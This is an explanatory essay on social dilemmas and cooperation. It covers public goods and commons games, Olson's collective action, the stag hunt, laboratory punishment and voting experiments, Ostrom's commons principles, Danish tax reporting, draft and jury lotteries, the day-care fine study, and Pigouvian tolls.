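# How agents can be brought to put the common good before their own preferences: mechanisms, costs and the example of human institutions

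## Why do agents fail to do what would benefit them all?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so. An agent is anything that chooses between actions and prefers some results to others, such as a person, a firm, a state, or a computer program that acts towards a goal. Fishing crews are in a social dilemma when each earns most by catching all it can, but together they catch more than the stock can sustain. Workers are in one when they would all like the higher wages that a union might win, but each would rather someone else paid the dues. Economists, political scientists and psychologists study social dilemmas mainly through small games with stated payoffs.

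Agents in a social dilemma may agree completely about what would be best for the group and still not do it, even if none of them is ignorant or spiteful. The arithmetic of a simple game shows why.

### Four players and a pool

In a public goods game, players pay into a pool, and the organiser multiplies the pool and shares it equally, whoever paid. Take four players with 20 tokens each. Each decides privately how many tokens to pay in and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it by four. If g₁ to g₄ are the four contributions, player 1 ends with

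20 − g₁ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

where 0.4 is the multiplier, 1.6, divided by the number of players.

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. If she contributes it to the pool, it becomes 1.6, of which she gets back 0.4 and the other three players share 1.2. She loses 0.6 and the group as a whole gains 0.6. This is true of every token, whatever the others do, so a player who wants as many tokens as possible for herself contributes nothing. All four can work this out, so each ends with the 20 tokens she started with. If they had all contributed everything, the pool would have grown from 80 to 128 and each would have had 32.

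The table gives one player's result when she keeps everything or gives everything, depending on how many of the other three give everything.

| Others who give all 20 | Her result if she keeps | Her result if she gives | Group total if she keeps | Group total if she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 80 | 92 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 | 92 | 104 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 104 | 116 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 | 116 | 128 |

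In every row she does better by 12 if she keeps, and the group does better by 12 if she gives.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. When all four players keep their tokens, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to giving on her own drops from 20 to 8. All four giving is not an equilibrium, since any player could go from 32 to 44 by keeping her tokens instead. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from all keeping to all giving would be a Pareto improvement, since every player would go from 20 to 32, but the players don't make the move because each would lose by switching alone.

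The player with 44 is a free rider, who benefits from the others' contributions without making one herself. Persuading her to contribute is hard because her own result would fall by 12, even though the group's total would rise from 116 to 128. Her joining in is therefore not a Pareto improvement. All four players do better when everybody gives than when nobody does, but she has nothing to gain from contributing once the other three already do.

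In a group of four, the dilemma also requires a multiplier between 1 and 4. Below 1, contributing reduces the total number of tokens, so nobody should do it. Above 4, each token contributed returns more than one token to the player who contributed it, so even selfish players will contribute everything.

### The pasture

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that anyone in the group can draw on and that overuse destroys. Free riders take too much from it, rather than contributing too little as they do in a public goods game. Each crew's catch also leaves fewer fish for the others, whereas one person's use of a streetlight leaves just as much light for the next.

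The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" gives the best-known account. It describes a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from that animal but bear only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, which falls on every herd. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow brings its owner 10 but reduces the yield of the pasture by 30. The owner's share of the damage is 3, so he is 7 better off and adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each gains 10 from his own cow and loses 3 to each of the ten new cows, so each ends up 20 worse off. Each then faces the same choice about the next cow. Hardin's reasoning is sound if the herdsmen decide separately and cannot hold one another to an agreement. That is a large assumption, since the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many commons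 whose users had made rules and kept to them. Where users fail to do so, the damage can be severe. The Atlantic cod population, heavily fished in the 1960s and 1970s, had collapsed by 1992.

### Why size matters

Three years before Hardin's essay, the economist Mancur Olson described much the same problem in organisations such as trade unions and lobbies. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will do nothing for their common interest unless someone compels them or offers them something extra, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. His reason is that achieving a common goal provides a public good, which he defined as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once others have it. The dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who want a tariff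 on imports of their crop. The tariff would raise the price for all of them, including those who paid no dues to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether it passes. The problem is worse in larger groups. Each member's share of the benefit is smaller, falling from a tenth in a group of ten to a millionth in a group of a million. Any one member, or any handful, is less likely to gain enough to provide the good without the rest. The group must also spend more on finding its members, bargaining with them and running an organisation before it gets any of the good.

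Each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If the four-player game had a thousand players and the same multiplier of 1.6, a player who gave a token would get back 0.0016 instead of 0.4. At the other extreme, Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gets so much of the benefit that he would gain from providing the good alone. Such a group will usually get some of the good, though often too little, and the member who wants it most tends to contribute more than his share. Between these extremes are groups small enough for members to notice who has stopped contributing. Olson thought these groups might or might not provide the good, because a member may keep contributing for fear that the others will stop if he does.

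Olson thought large groups could get their members to act in the common interest only through selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they have done their part. His best evidence is taxation. Citizens get law, order and defence from the state, and many feel strong loyalty to it, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions. He also pointed to groups that never organise. Consumers have a common interest in opposing laws that raise the prices they pay, but there is no major country where most of them belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

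The link Olson drew between group size and failure is weaker than it looks. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver objected that the cost of many public goods does not grow with the number of people who enjoy them, so a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing to pay. They also pointed out that early contributions sometimes make later ones more productive, so a few enthusiasts can draw in the rest. Olson himself allowed that group size matters mostly because it affects whether anyone notices what one member does.

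A group's common interest, moreover, may not be shared by people outside the group. One of Olson's leading examples is an industry whose firms would all profit if they all cut output and let the price rise. They fail to do so because each firm would rather the others made the cuts, and this failure benefits their customers, who pay less. Olson noted that a tariff, similarly, may be a public good to the industry that lobbied for it, while its removal would be a public good to those who buy the product.

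### When the obstacle is doubt

All of this supposes that agents care only about their own payoffs, and many people don't. In *Are people conditionally cooperative*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had people play a public goods game once, with the same return of 0.4 per token, and asked each of them how much they would give if they knew what the others had given. About a third were free riders and half were conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, though one experiment cannot settle the exact shares. When a group with both kinds of people plays repeatedly, contributions usually start well above zero and then fall, as the conditional cooperators see that others are giving less than they are and cut back.

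A conditional cooperator, then, needs to know whether the others will cooperate, and the stag hunt isolates this question. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the game to a passage in which Rousseau describes men hunting a deer. Each man knows he must stay at his post if they are to catch it, but if a hare runs past him, he will chase it without hesitating. Suppose there are two hunters, and each values a share of the deer at 10 and a hare at 6. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but he gets nothing if he waits for the deer alone. If both wait, a hunter who leaves gets 6 instead of 10, and if both chase hares, a hunter who returns to his post gets nothing instead of 6. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, whereas the public goods game has only one, and neither hunter is tempted to cheat in the better outcome.

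The hunters may still end up with hares. If a hunter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his partner will stay, he can expect 5 from waiting for the deer and is sure of 6 from the hare. He should wait only if he puts that chance above 60 per cent. Larger hunts are more likely to fail. Suppose each man is 90 per cent reliable and the deer escapes unless everyone stays. In a party of four, the chance that the other three will stay is 73 per cent, so waiting is worth 7.3 to each hunter. In a party of ten, the chance falls to 39 per cent and waiting is worth only 3.9, so each hunter should take the hare, even though all ten would prefer the deer.

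In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2003) finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together although neither has promised the other anything. Both do best if both row, but if one stops, the other's rowing is wasted.

The remedy depends on which of these games a group is in. One test is whether an agent would cooperate if it were certain that all the others would. In a stag hunt it would, so anything that makes the others more predictable, such as a conversation or a good record, may be enough. In a public goods game among selfish players, that certainty doesn't help, because keeping pays 12 more than giving, whatever the others do. Getting these players to give requires changing their payoffs or their preferences.

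### Sacrifices that come back and sacrifices that don't

Doubt and temptation are both obstacles to arrangements that would leave every member better off. Each member of such an arrangement makes a repaid sacrifice, which means that he gives something up now and recovers the loss because others make their own sacrifices or compensate him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the example of air pollution. One person who pollutes less makes no noticeable difference, even to himself, so he has no selfish reason to do it, and we pass laws that force people to pollute less. A driver who pays for a cleaner exhaust under such a law gets cleaner air in return, because everybody else has to fit one too. If that air is worth more to him than the cost of the exhaust, he has good reason to vote for the law.

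If nobody repays an agent's sacrifice, the agent ends up worse off than if the group had not acted, even after everyone has done their part. For example, when a government floods a valley for a reservoir, the water may be worth far more to the city downstream than the farms were to the farmers, but the farmers still lose if nobody compensates them.

A small change to the public goods game produces the same result. All four players pay in their 20 tokens as before, and the pool still grows to 128, but only the first three share it. They get almost 43 each and the fourth gets nothing, though he would have kept his 20 if nobody had paid in. The group's total is the same as when each player got 32. But the fourth player would never agree to the scheme out of self-interest, and no amount of trust in the others would change his mind, because he loses even when everyone pays in.

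Compensation would leave all four better off than when they began. If the three gave him 8 each, he would have 24 and they would have nearly 35. Such a payment is possible whenever a sacrifice raises the total and the winners can transfer their gains. But the winners may not make it, because once he has paid in, each of them is better off keeping the 8. Some losers also cannot be compensated, such as a soldier who dies holding a bridge.

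A sacrifice that brings no return is different from one that would be repaid if everyone gave. If only two of the four players give in the original game, those two end with 16, less than the 20 they started with, because the other two held back. A rule that made everyone give would fix this. The same rule would make the loss certain for the player left out of the sharing, since he would have to give and would get nothing back.

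Comparing schemes by their totals already uses a measure of social welfare, a single measure of how well the group is doing. Unless another rule is named, social welfare here means the sum of the members' payoffs. By that measure, the equal split and the one that leaves a player with nothing are equally good, because both total 128. This is one reason many philosophers and economists dispute the measure.

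Whether a player has made a sacrifice also depends on the baseline. A player who gives while the other three give ends with 32. She has given up 12 compared with the 44 she could have had by keeping her contribution, but gained 12 compared with the 20 she would have had if nobody had given. Both descriptions are correct, and people who disagree about whether cooperation is a sacrifice are often using different baselines. Olson also used two baselines to separate punishments from rewards. He measured a punishment against the position of a member who had paid his share and been left alone, and a reward against that of a member who had paid nothing and gone without the reward.

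Whether a sacrifice counts as repaid depends on the second standard, which is what the agent would have had if the group had not acted. This is easy to work out in a game and much harder in a fishery. A skipper who keeps to a quota lands less this year than she could, but probably more over ten years than she would if every crew fished without limit until the stock failed, so her sacrifice is repaid. Another skipper who is about to retire, or who can take his boat to other waters when the fish run out, may lose from the same quota even by this more generous standard.

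## How do human institutions get people to bear costs for others?

A skipper who keeps to a fishing quota recoups what she gives up only if the other crews keep to theirs. Human groups try to secure this kind of cooperation by punishing people who take too much, voting on rules, hiring someone to keep watch, and drawing lots for duties that nobody wants. Under most of these arrangements, each person can hope to get back more than they gave up. In a lottery, however, whoever loses the draw does the duty for everyone else, and the result is fair only in that any of them could have lost.

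Laboratory experiments are a good place to start, because an experimenter can add one device to a game and leave the rest alone.

### Why goodwill runs down

To identify conditional cooperators, Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students in Zurich fill in a table showing how many tokens they would contribute for each average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. A four-sided die then picked one member of each group, whose table determined her actual contribution, so a careless or boastful answer could cost her money. Of the 22 conditional cooperators, only four matched the average exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Another six students roughly matched the average up to ten tokens, then gave less as it rose further.

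If conditional cooperators always give a little less than they see others give, contributions will fall even in a group with no one else. Contributions also fall if they match others exactly but the group contains a free rider. Suppose three of four players each give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. They are no less generous than before, but they can respond to the free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other two contributors.

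### Punishment among equals

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players direct their response at the person who provoked it. Their 112 students played the same four-player game. In one version, players saw what each of the others had paid in and could then assign up to ten penalty points to any of them. Each point reduced the target's income for that round by 10 per cent. The punisher paid between one token for a single point and 30 tokens for ten.

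A selfish player would not buy a point, at least in the last round, because it costs tokens and brings nothing back. If everyone is selfish and knows the others are, the threat is not credible and contributions should be zero with or without it. The students behaved quite differently. In the table, "strangers" played in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, and "partners" stayed with the same three people for ten rounds.

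| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the partners contributed everything they had, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, whichever version came first.

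Among partners, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average, and so lost about two-thirds of her income for the round. Smaller shortfalls drew smaller penalties. Partners who received points after giving less than their full 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases.

Punishing free riders costs tokens, and it is itself a public good, since everyone in the group benefits when a free rider reforms, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose three players each give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing, so that she has 44 and they have 24 each. If each of the three spends a token on one punishment point against her, she loses 30 per cent and drops to 30.8, which is less than the 32 she would have had by contributing. If one of the three keeps his token, she loses only 20 per cent and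 ends with 35.2, so she still gains by free riding. The player who kept his token is a second-order free rider, meaning that he leaves the cost of punishing free riders to others.

But the second dilemma is easier to solve than the first. A punisher in this example gives up one token, while someone who contributes fully gives up 12. Punishers also give up less as people learn to contribute, because there is less to punish. Modest resentment may then be enough to motivate them. Fehr and Gächter think resentment drives punishment, because people strongly dislike contributing while others hold back. Strangers punished even though most of the benefit would go to whoever the target played with next. The results were much the same in further sessions where two players could never meet twice.

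At first, punishment lowered the groups' income, because the penalties destroyed tokens and contributions had not yet risen much. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, and by the tenth their gain was about 20 per cent. Strangers earned more with it only in the last two rounds. The average partner who stayed long enough therefore recovered what he had spent on contributing and punishing, but a stranger who paid to punish somebody in the second round probably never got his tokens back.

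### Would anyone choose to live under it?

If people lose income at first, they might avoid any group in which others can punish them. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) tested this with a design that researchers have since copied with language-model agents. The 84 participants played for 30 rounds in populations of 12. At the start of each round, everyone chose between two communities, each with its own pool. In one community, after contributing, members could spend tokens to reward or penalise one another, while in the other they could do neither. Each token spent gave the target one token as a reward or took away three as a penalty.

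Only 37 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round. Here too the losses came early, with members earning about six tokens a round less than outsiders in the opening rounds. Those who joined later avoided these losses. By the last round 93 per cent were in the sanctioning community, paying in 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4 out of a possible 52 (everyone received a second 20 tokens each round). The few people left in the other community paid in 3.2 and earned 41.9. Second-order free riding was also common, as only about 22 per cent of the high contributors punished anyone.

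Seven populations of 12 is a small sample, so in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. They set three tests in advance. By the last round, most people had to be in the sanctioning community, and its members had to be contributing more and earning more than the others. Five laboratories passed all three. In the other two, 83 per cent had joined by the end in Warsaw but only 64 per cent in Oxford, and the difference in earnings was not statistically significant in either. Contributions were higher in the sanctioning community in all seven laboratories. The initial reluctance to join did not replicate, since between 53 and 69 per cent chose the sanctioning community in the first round.

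I would not read too much into the 93 per cent, then, but the general pattern looks solid for European students.

### Punishing the people who give most

The restriction to Europe matters. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools around the world. The students stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The table shows average contributions in six of the places.

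| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 places. Students punished free riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, but antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher, was rare in Boston and common in Muscat and Athens. Where it was common, people had much less reason to raise their contributions, since they might be punished for it. Across the 16 places, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90.

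Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors, and players who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Some people may also dislike looking bad next to someone more generous. But some of the punishment may not be hostile, because the definition includes punishing someone who gave the same amount as the punisher, who may want both of them to give more.

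Antisocial punishment was also heavier in places where the rule of law is weak and where people are more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This fits the idea that punishment works when people already agree on what deserves it. But a comparison of 16 groups of students cannot separate the effect of the rule of law from the other differences between places like Boston and Athens, and it is weak evidence of how whole nations behave.

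One way to reduce antisocial punishment is to take the power to punish away from people with grudges. In a later experiment reported by Fehr, such punishment almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions. Herrmann and his colleagues see their own results as a further reason why modern societies disapprove of revenge and leave punishment to the state.

### Rules that people vote for

In all these experiments the experimenter wrote the rules, even when people could choose which set to live under. A rule may work better when the people subject to it have adopted it themselves, but this is hard to test because groups that vote for a rule against cheating may contain more people who would not have cheated anyway.

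Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem with an experiment. Players formed groups of four and played ten rounds in changing pairs, each choosing to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 50 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, he got 60 and the other got 10. The group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while his partner cooperated, which would cut his 60 points to 48. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. It told the players whether the votes had counted and whether the fine applied, and they then played ten more rounds.

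The researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group's vote or the computer had imposed it. The fine increased cooperation by 40 per cent more when it was imposed by vote.

With the fine in place, the game is very similar to the stag hunt. A player whose partner cooperates gets 50 points for cooperating too and 48 for not doing so. If his partner does not cooperate, he gets 10 points for cooperating and 40 for not doing so. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if he is at least about 94 per cent sure that his partner will cooperate, and a rule that the group has chosen may make players surer of one another than a rule from a machine would. A reanalysis, *The Democracy Effect*, is consistent with this reading. It confirmed the original result with a different statistical method but found no such effect in a second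 experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may help less when people do not need to predict what others will do.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive, but it has the selection problem that the experiment was designed to avoid. Dal Bó and his co-authors cite work showing that farmers break irrigation rules less often if they helped write them, and that Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion.

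### A mountain commons

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. She concluded that the lasting ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles. One of her cases, drawn from Margaret McKean's research, is a set of Japanese villages near Mount Fuji that for centuries shared mountain land that supplied fodder, thatch, firewood and poles.

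The first principle is to define clearly both the resource and who may use it. In these villages, households held the right to use the commons, and outsiders had no such right. The village kept track of which households had it. A household did not get a larger share for having more children, and it needed permission to split in two.

Ostrom's second principle is that the rules should suit the place and that what people take should be related to what they contribute. The village headman set the day when people could start cutting each kind of plant, so that it had time to grow and seed. The village also limited how much each household could take of scarcer products. Each household owed labour, such as helping with the yearly burning of the grassland. The village recorded who turned up, and accepted illness but not being busy as an excuse for absence.

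Villages appointed "detectives" to patrol the commons. In some places this was a prestigious job for young men, and in others all the eligible men took turns. Detectives could demand cash and saké from people they caught. Rewarding detectives or rotating the job helped solve the problem of second-order free riding, in which people leave the work of enforcement to others. Ostrom's fourth principle is that monitors should be users of the commons or answer to those users.

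The penalty for a first or minor offence might be a bottle of saké. For something worse, the village could seize the harvest along with the offender's tools and horse, and keep them until he paid a fine. The next penalties were degrees of ostracism, and the last was banishment. Ostrom thought a light first penalty was useful even though a bottle of saké can hardly have outweighed the gain from an illegal cartload of fodder. It reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that the detectives are catching people, which conditional cooperators want to know. It also lets a household in an emergency break the rule once without becoming an enemy of the village.

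*How rules change.* Most of the people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. Here the heads of households met in an assembly, and the rules could be applied flexibly between meetings. A former detective told McKean that he once caught a crowd of people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and would have lost the crop by waiting, and they thought the headman had set the date too late. The village acknowledged that they had broken the rule but did not treat them as thieves, and had them donate to the school instead of paying the usual penalty.

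That episode also illustrates the principle that users need a cheap, local way to settle disputes. Under the last two principles, the government must at least tolerate the users' right to organise, and small groups should manage parts of a large resource within a wider body that manages the whole.

Ostrom drew these principles from cases she chose, so they do not prove that a commons with all eight will last. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles generally well supported. But we still cannot tell from such studies which features make a commons last, because a village that keeps good records and holds regular assemblies is probably well run in many other ways too.

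Households that waited until opening day usually benefited from their sacrifice, because the hillside still grew grass the next year. The boundary that made this possible also kept out landless newcomers, who gave up access to the mountain and got nothing in return.

### Agreements with and without penalties

When a village has both assemblies and penalties, it is hard to tell whether people keep their agreements because they made them or because they fear punishment. Thomas Hobbes took the second view, writing that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, separated the effects of agreement and punishment in the laboratory.

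Groups of eight repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a common pool, where each token earned less as the group put in more. If everyone pursued their own advantage, they would put too much into the pool and lose most of the gain it could yield. The researchers measured how much of that gain each group achieved.

| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of the possible gain | After the cost of penalties |
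|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Punish, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then adopt penalties of their own | 93% | 90% |

Punishment without discussion left the players worse off than no punishment, once its cost was subtracted. Discussion alone helped a great deal even though nothing bound the players to keep their promises, so Hobbes was wrong, at least about these groups, that promises need enforcement. Groups that talked once, agreed on a plan and chose to have penalties did best, and they rarely needed to use the penalties.

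That last figure comes from only a handful of groups, and those that adopted penalties may have been more cooperative to begin with. Fehr and Gächter also point out that these players stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so they had selfish reasons both to cooperate and to punish. Still, the result agrees with the field cases, which suggest that penalties work best when they support an agreement people have already reached. Students in the Zurich experiments managed without discussion, but perhaps "give what the others give" is too obvious a rule to need any.

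### Taxes and the employer's report

A whole country cannot agree face to face on what each person will contribute, and Olson pointed out that no major modern state has lived on voluntary contributions. Fear of an audit seems too weak to explain why people pay as much tax as they do. Most people in rich countries are unlikely to face a serious audit in any given year, and the usual penalties are modest, so a selfish person who weighed the odds should cheat far more than people seem to. Many economists therefore suspected that taxpayers had a sense of duty.

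Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, warning them of a possible audit.

Taxpayers evaded tax on well under 1 per cent of the income that an employer, bank or pension fund had reported to the tax authority, but on around 40 per cent of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Total evasion was low because employers, banks and pension funds had reported about 95 per cent of income. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported, but had no effect on the rest.

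An employee's wages are hard to hide because her employer reports them to the tax authority. To cheat, she would need the employer to report a false figure, and a large firm that did this for hundreds of staff would have to rely on every one of them to keep quiet. The arrangement depends on cheap monitoring by somebody with little to gain from lying, rather than on anyone's public spirit, much as the Japanese villages relied on their detectives.

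Cash leaves few traces, so the audits probably missed some of the evasion in self-reported income, and the true gap may be wider. Duty still seems to play a part, since many of the self-employed reported honestly when they could have cheated, and Danes vote for the parties that run this system. Someone who would rather pay than see the state collapse, but doesn't want to be the only one paying, has good reason to support a rule that makes cheating hard for everyone.

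Whether taxpayers get back what they pay depends on who they are and what the state buys. Most people probably get more from defence, courts and clean air than they pay for them, and would accept the tax if everyone else paid too. Some taxes pay for help to people who could never pay it back. A healthy, well-paid worker may think of these taxes as insurance against misfortune, which he might gladly have bought before he knew how his life would go. Looking back late in a fortunate career, though, he has made a sacrifice that was not repaid. A progressive rate divides that sacrifice by ability to pay but doesn't repay it.

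### Drawing lots

Some burdens cannbe divided among everyone as a tax can. A two-week trial needs the same twelve jurors throughout, and an army may need a tenth of the young men for two years. Volunteers may be too few, or may all come from the poorest families, so many states have picked people by lot.

Suppose a village of 100 people needs one person to do a job that costs her 50 and gives everyone, herself included, a benefit of 2. The job is worth doing, since it produces 200 in total, but no selfish person would volunteer, because she would end up 48 worse off. Under a fair lottery, each villager has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 50, an expected cost of 0.5, in return for a certain benefit of 2. Each can therefore expect to gain 1.5, and if the villagers care only about expected gain, they should all vote for the lottery. But the person chosen will still be 48 worse off than if the village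 had done nothing.

When a draft lottery picks one person in 100, the gamble is worth taking for everyone before the draw, even though only 99 gain and the one picked ends up with a loss. This explains why people can accept a draft in advance, but it gives the person picked no selfish reason to turn up afterwards, so states back their lotteries with fines and prison.

Compensation can make up for the cost that one person bears for others. If all 100 villagers, including the loser, pay 0.5 into a fund for her, she gets 50 and everyone is certain to end up 1.5 ahead. Jury pay compensates people only partly. Federal courts in the United States pay jurors 50 dollars a day, which is less than most people earn, although the law also stops employers from dismissing them for serving. A salaried juror whose employer keeps paying her may lose only time, while a self-employed plumber loses most of his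 income during the trial. No payment can compensate a conscript who dies, though his family may receive a pension.

Exemptions reduce the cost when they excuse people for whom the duty would be unusually hard, such as the only carer of a small child. They also raise everyone else's chance of being chosen. If 50 of the 100 villagers are exempt, the expected cost to each of the others doubles to 1, which is still less than the benefit of 2. If 80 are exempt, the other 20 face an expected cost of 2.5 each and would be better off voting against the scheme. Exemptions based on wealth or status cause particular anger. During the American Civil War, the Union's 1863 draft law let a man avoid service by paying $300 or finding a substitute, and the start of the draft in New York set off days of deadly riots. By contrast, England and Wales in 2004 ended most of the exemptions that had let lawyers,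 clergy and doctors avoid jury service.

A lottery is fair only if the chances are equal, and a badly run draw can make them unequal by accident. For the American draft lottery of 1969, officials put each date of the year in a capsule and drew the capsules from a large jar. They had not mixed the capsules properly, so men born late in the year were too likely to be drawn early.

Over a lifetime, jurors get back nearly as much as they give, because someone who serves once also benefits for decades from a system that other people's service keeps going. Wartime conscripts get back much less, because those who come home share the country's safety with everyone who stayed behind, and those who are killed don't live to benefit from it.

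### When a fine makes things worse

The fines and penalties discussed so far mostly help, but *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a fine that made things worse. Parents at day-care centres in Israel sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. Arriving on time was a small inconvenience that most parents accepted for the teacher's sake without any penalty.

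Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres over four weeks, then had six of the centres introduce a fine for twelve weeks. Parents who came more than ten minutes late owed ten shekels per child, which was small compared with the monthly fee, and paid it to the centre rather than to the teacher who had waited. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

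One of the two main explanations is that the fine crowded out goodwill. Parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but once they could pay for the extra time, they thought of it as something they had bought. The bad feeling did not return when the fine was removed. The other explanation is that parents learned how slight the consequences of lateness were, without any change in their feelings. Their agreement with the centre had not specified a penalty, and a cautious parent might have imagined losing the place. Once the fine was set at ten shekels, parents knew they risked little by being late, and they still knew this after it was removed. Both explanations fit the increase in late arrivals and its persistence.

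The evidence is more limited than the study's fame suggests. The study covered ten centres in one city, and the original data gave only weekly averages for each centre, so they cannot show whether many parents became slightly less punctual or a few stopped trying to be on time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, returned to the question with the same design and more detailed measurement. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, tested the finding with survey experiments on people recruited online. This gave them more control over the circumstances, but survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a parent delayed by a real meeting may not do what she would tell a researcher.

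Fines can still work. The Danish audits and the Zurich penalties both changed behaviour in the expected direction, and a fine of a thousand shekels would surely have brought the parents in on time. A small, fixed penalty seems risky when people were already complying mostly out of consideration. The first penalty in the Japanese villages was also small, but it rose with each offence. A household that treated a bottle of saké as the price of an extra cartload of fodder would have found the price going up each time, and could eventually have lost its place in the village.

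## Can payments and penalties make giving way each agent's best choice?

The ten-shekel fine at the Israeli day-care centres was too small to make parents punctual. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed setting a charge equal to the cost that a person's choice imposes on everyone else. Someone who pays it and goes ahead probably gains more than the others lose. One of Pigou's examples was a pair of roads.

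### A toll on the short road

Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads to the same town. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do and 60 if they all do. The short road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it and everyone needs 60 minutes. If half of them switched to the wide road, the average would fall to 45 minutes and no one's trip would take longer. But the split would not last, because anyone on the wide road could save almost 30 minutes by switching back.

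When 500 drivers are on the short road, one more car adds 0.06 minutes to each of their journeys, or 30 minutes in all, so Pigou's rule gives a toll worth 30 minutes. At an even split, the short road takes 30 minutes, and the toll brings the total to the equivalent of the 60 minutes on the wide road. If more than half the drivers use the short road, the total exceeds 60 minutes and some of them switch to the wide road.

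The toll alone leaves no driver better off. Half of them spend 60 minutes on the road, and the other half spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30. The whole benefit is in the toll revenue. If the authority shares it equally among all 1,000 drivers, each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes, which lowers their total from 60 minutes to 45. The authority must share the revenue with everyone, because returning it only to those who paid would cancel out the toll.

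With an equal refund, this toll is a Pareto improvement even if some drivers value their time much more than others. Anyone can take the wide road, spend the same 60 minutes as before and keep the refund, and those who pay the toll do so because they prefer it. With real tolls, however, diverted traffic usually slows the other road too, so a driver who cannot afford the toll may lose time worth more than the refund.

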